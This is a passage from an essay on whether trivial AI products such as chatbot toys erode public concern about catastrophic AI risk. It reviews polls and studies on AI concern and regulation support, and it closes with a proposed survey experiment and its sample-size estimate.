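Hoes and Gilardi's results provide a little more evidence. Their participants rated catastrophic outcomes as less likely than present harms, but thought the impact would be about as large if they happened. Many people seem to doubt that a catastrophe will occur, which is different from finding the idea funny. Reading about catastrophe also raised participants' estimates of what AI could do, even though by 2024 most had presumably seen a chatbot make a foolish mistake.

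Trivial products could still give people a false idea of what AI can do. Cheap toys may run on models far weaker than the best ones available in 2026. Someone whose main experience of AI is a toy that can't spell would have almost no evidence about a model that can break into a company's network.

Fiction may mislead people in a similar way. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* lead people to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. If so, some of the trivialization began decades before companies put chatbots into toys.

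### What people tell pollsters

Public concern about AI in the United States rose and then held steady as trivial AI products spread. If those products were wearing it out, it should have fallen. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, regularly asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was 50% in 2025.

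Concern levelled off after 2023, possibly because of fatigue or because most people who were likely to become concerned already were. Pew's question doesn't separate concern about catastrophe from concern about job losses or annoying customer service.

Concern about losing control of AI also looks fairly stable in the polls that do cover it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of people who say they are concerned has held steady at around 60%. They add that other polls give conflicting results on whether concern about AI is falling, and they found no strong evidence that concern about its most extreme risks is growing.

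Support for regulation was high in 2025. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. In a European poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 84% thought AI in the workplace needed careful management. But favouring rules in a survey is easy, because people give up nothing and don't have to choose between AI and other problems.

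When people have to choose between problems, they rank AI low. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Public concern about AI thus seems widespread but not strong. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, political insiders and institutions mostly decide what happens. The low ranking doesn't show that trivial AI products have worn people out, because earlier surveys also found that the public gave AI risks low priority.

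These national polls predate the toy bans and rogue agents of 2026, so they don't measure public reaction to those events. A small survey from March 2026 suggests that serious warnings could still persuade people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

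Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The event shows that some newcomers will still listen. It doesn't show that the general public will, because people who choose to spend an evening on human extinction are not typical, and they answered the second survey right after hearing the arguments.

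### Can a bad toy build support for wider rules?

A rival view holds that most people come to care about AI through everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children because these subjects feel personally relevant. They expect the resulting pressure to help produce rules that also reduce the most serious risks.

Their argument relies partly on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Parents can picture a child confiding in a chatbot more easily than an AI takeover. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches may reflect curiosity rather than support for regulation, but the timing suggests that a concrete harm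 drew more interest than abstract warnings.

A teenager's suicide is a grave failure, though, so this is better evidence about serious harm from ordinary products than about silly products. Toys are somewhere in between. A toy bear that talks about bondage may seem absurd to a childless reader but alarming to a parent. In the message test, messages about children were the most consistently effective, and even people without children ranked the theme second.

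Concern about everyday harm also has to lead people to support rules for other kinds of AI. A ban on chatbot toys doesn't restrict models that can find weaknesses in computer networks, and it may leave voters feeling that the government has dealt with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test whether people who respond to a message about children go on to support limits on the most capable models. Their focus groups give some reason to doubt it, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action.

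Lawmakers can respond to a problem with one product by writing a broad law, as Congress did in 1968 after some televisions gave off too many X-rays. A scandal over an AI toy could lead to a general duty to test AI before sale, or only to a rule about toys. The outcome probably depends as much on who drafts the bill as on how worried the public is.

### An experiment to settle it

Two surveys include most of what a direct test of this question would need. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of 24 situations in which someone uses AI, either with or without a description of something going wrong. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked about minor errors, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and also about more serious harms, loss of human control and the value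 of safety testing.

A new study would need several groups to tell the explanations apart. A control group would read neutral news. Each of the other groups would read either a funny story about an AI toy, a serious story about the same toy, a month of serious stories about AI toys, or an alarming story unrelated to AI. Everyone would then read the same warning about a catastrophic AI risk and say how concerned they were. The table shows how each explanation's main prediction differs from the control group.

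| What people read first | Crowding out | Fatigue | Trivialization | Everyday harms build concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funny toy story | Little change | Little change | Lower concern | Little change |
| One serious story about the same toy | Lower concern | Little change | Little change | Higher concern |
| A month of serious toy stories | Lower concern | Lower concern | Little change | Higher concern |
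| An alarming story unrelated to AI | Lower concern | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The effects might be small, so the study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the five groups, or 8,000 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments.

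The researchers should also measure what people do, since expressing concern is easy. They could invite participants to sign a petition for mandatory testing of the most capable models, or to write to their representative. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasts. Ideally, some participants would receive a daily news digest for several months, with the share of trivial AI stories set at random, because a ten-minute survey is too short to wear out anyone's attention.
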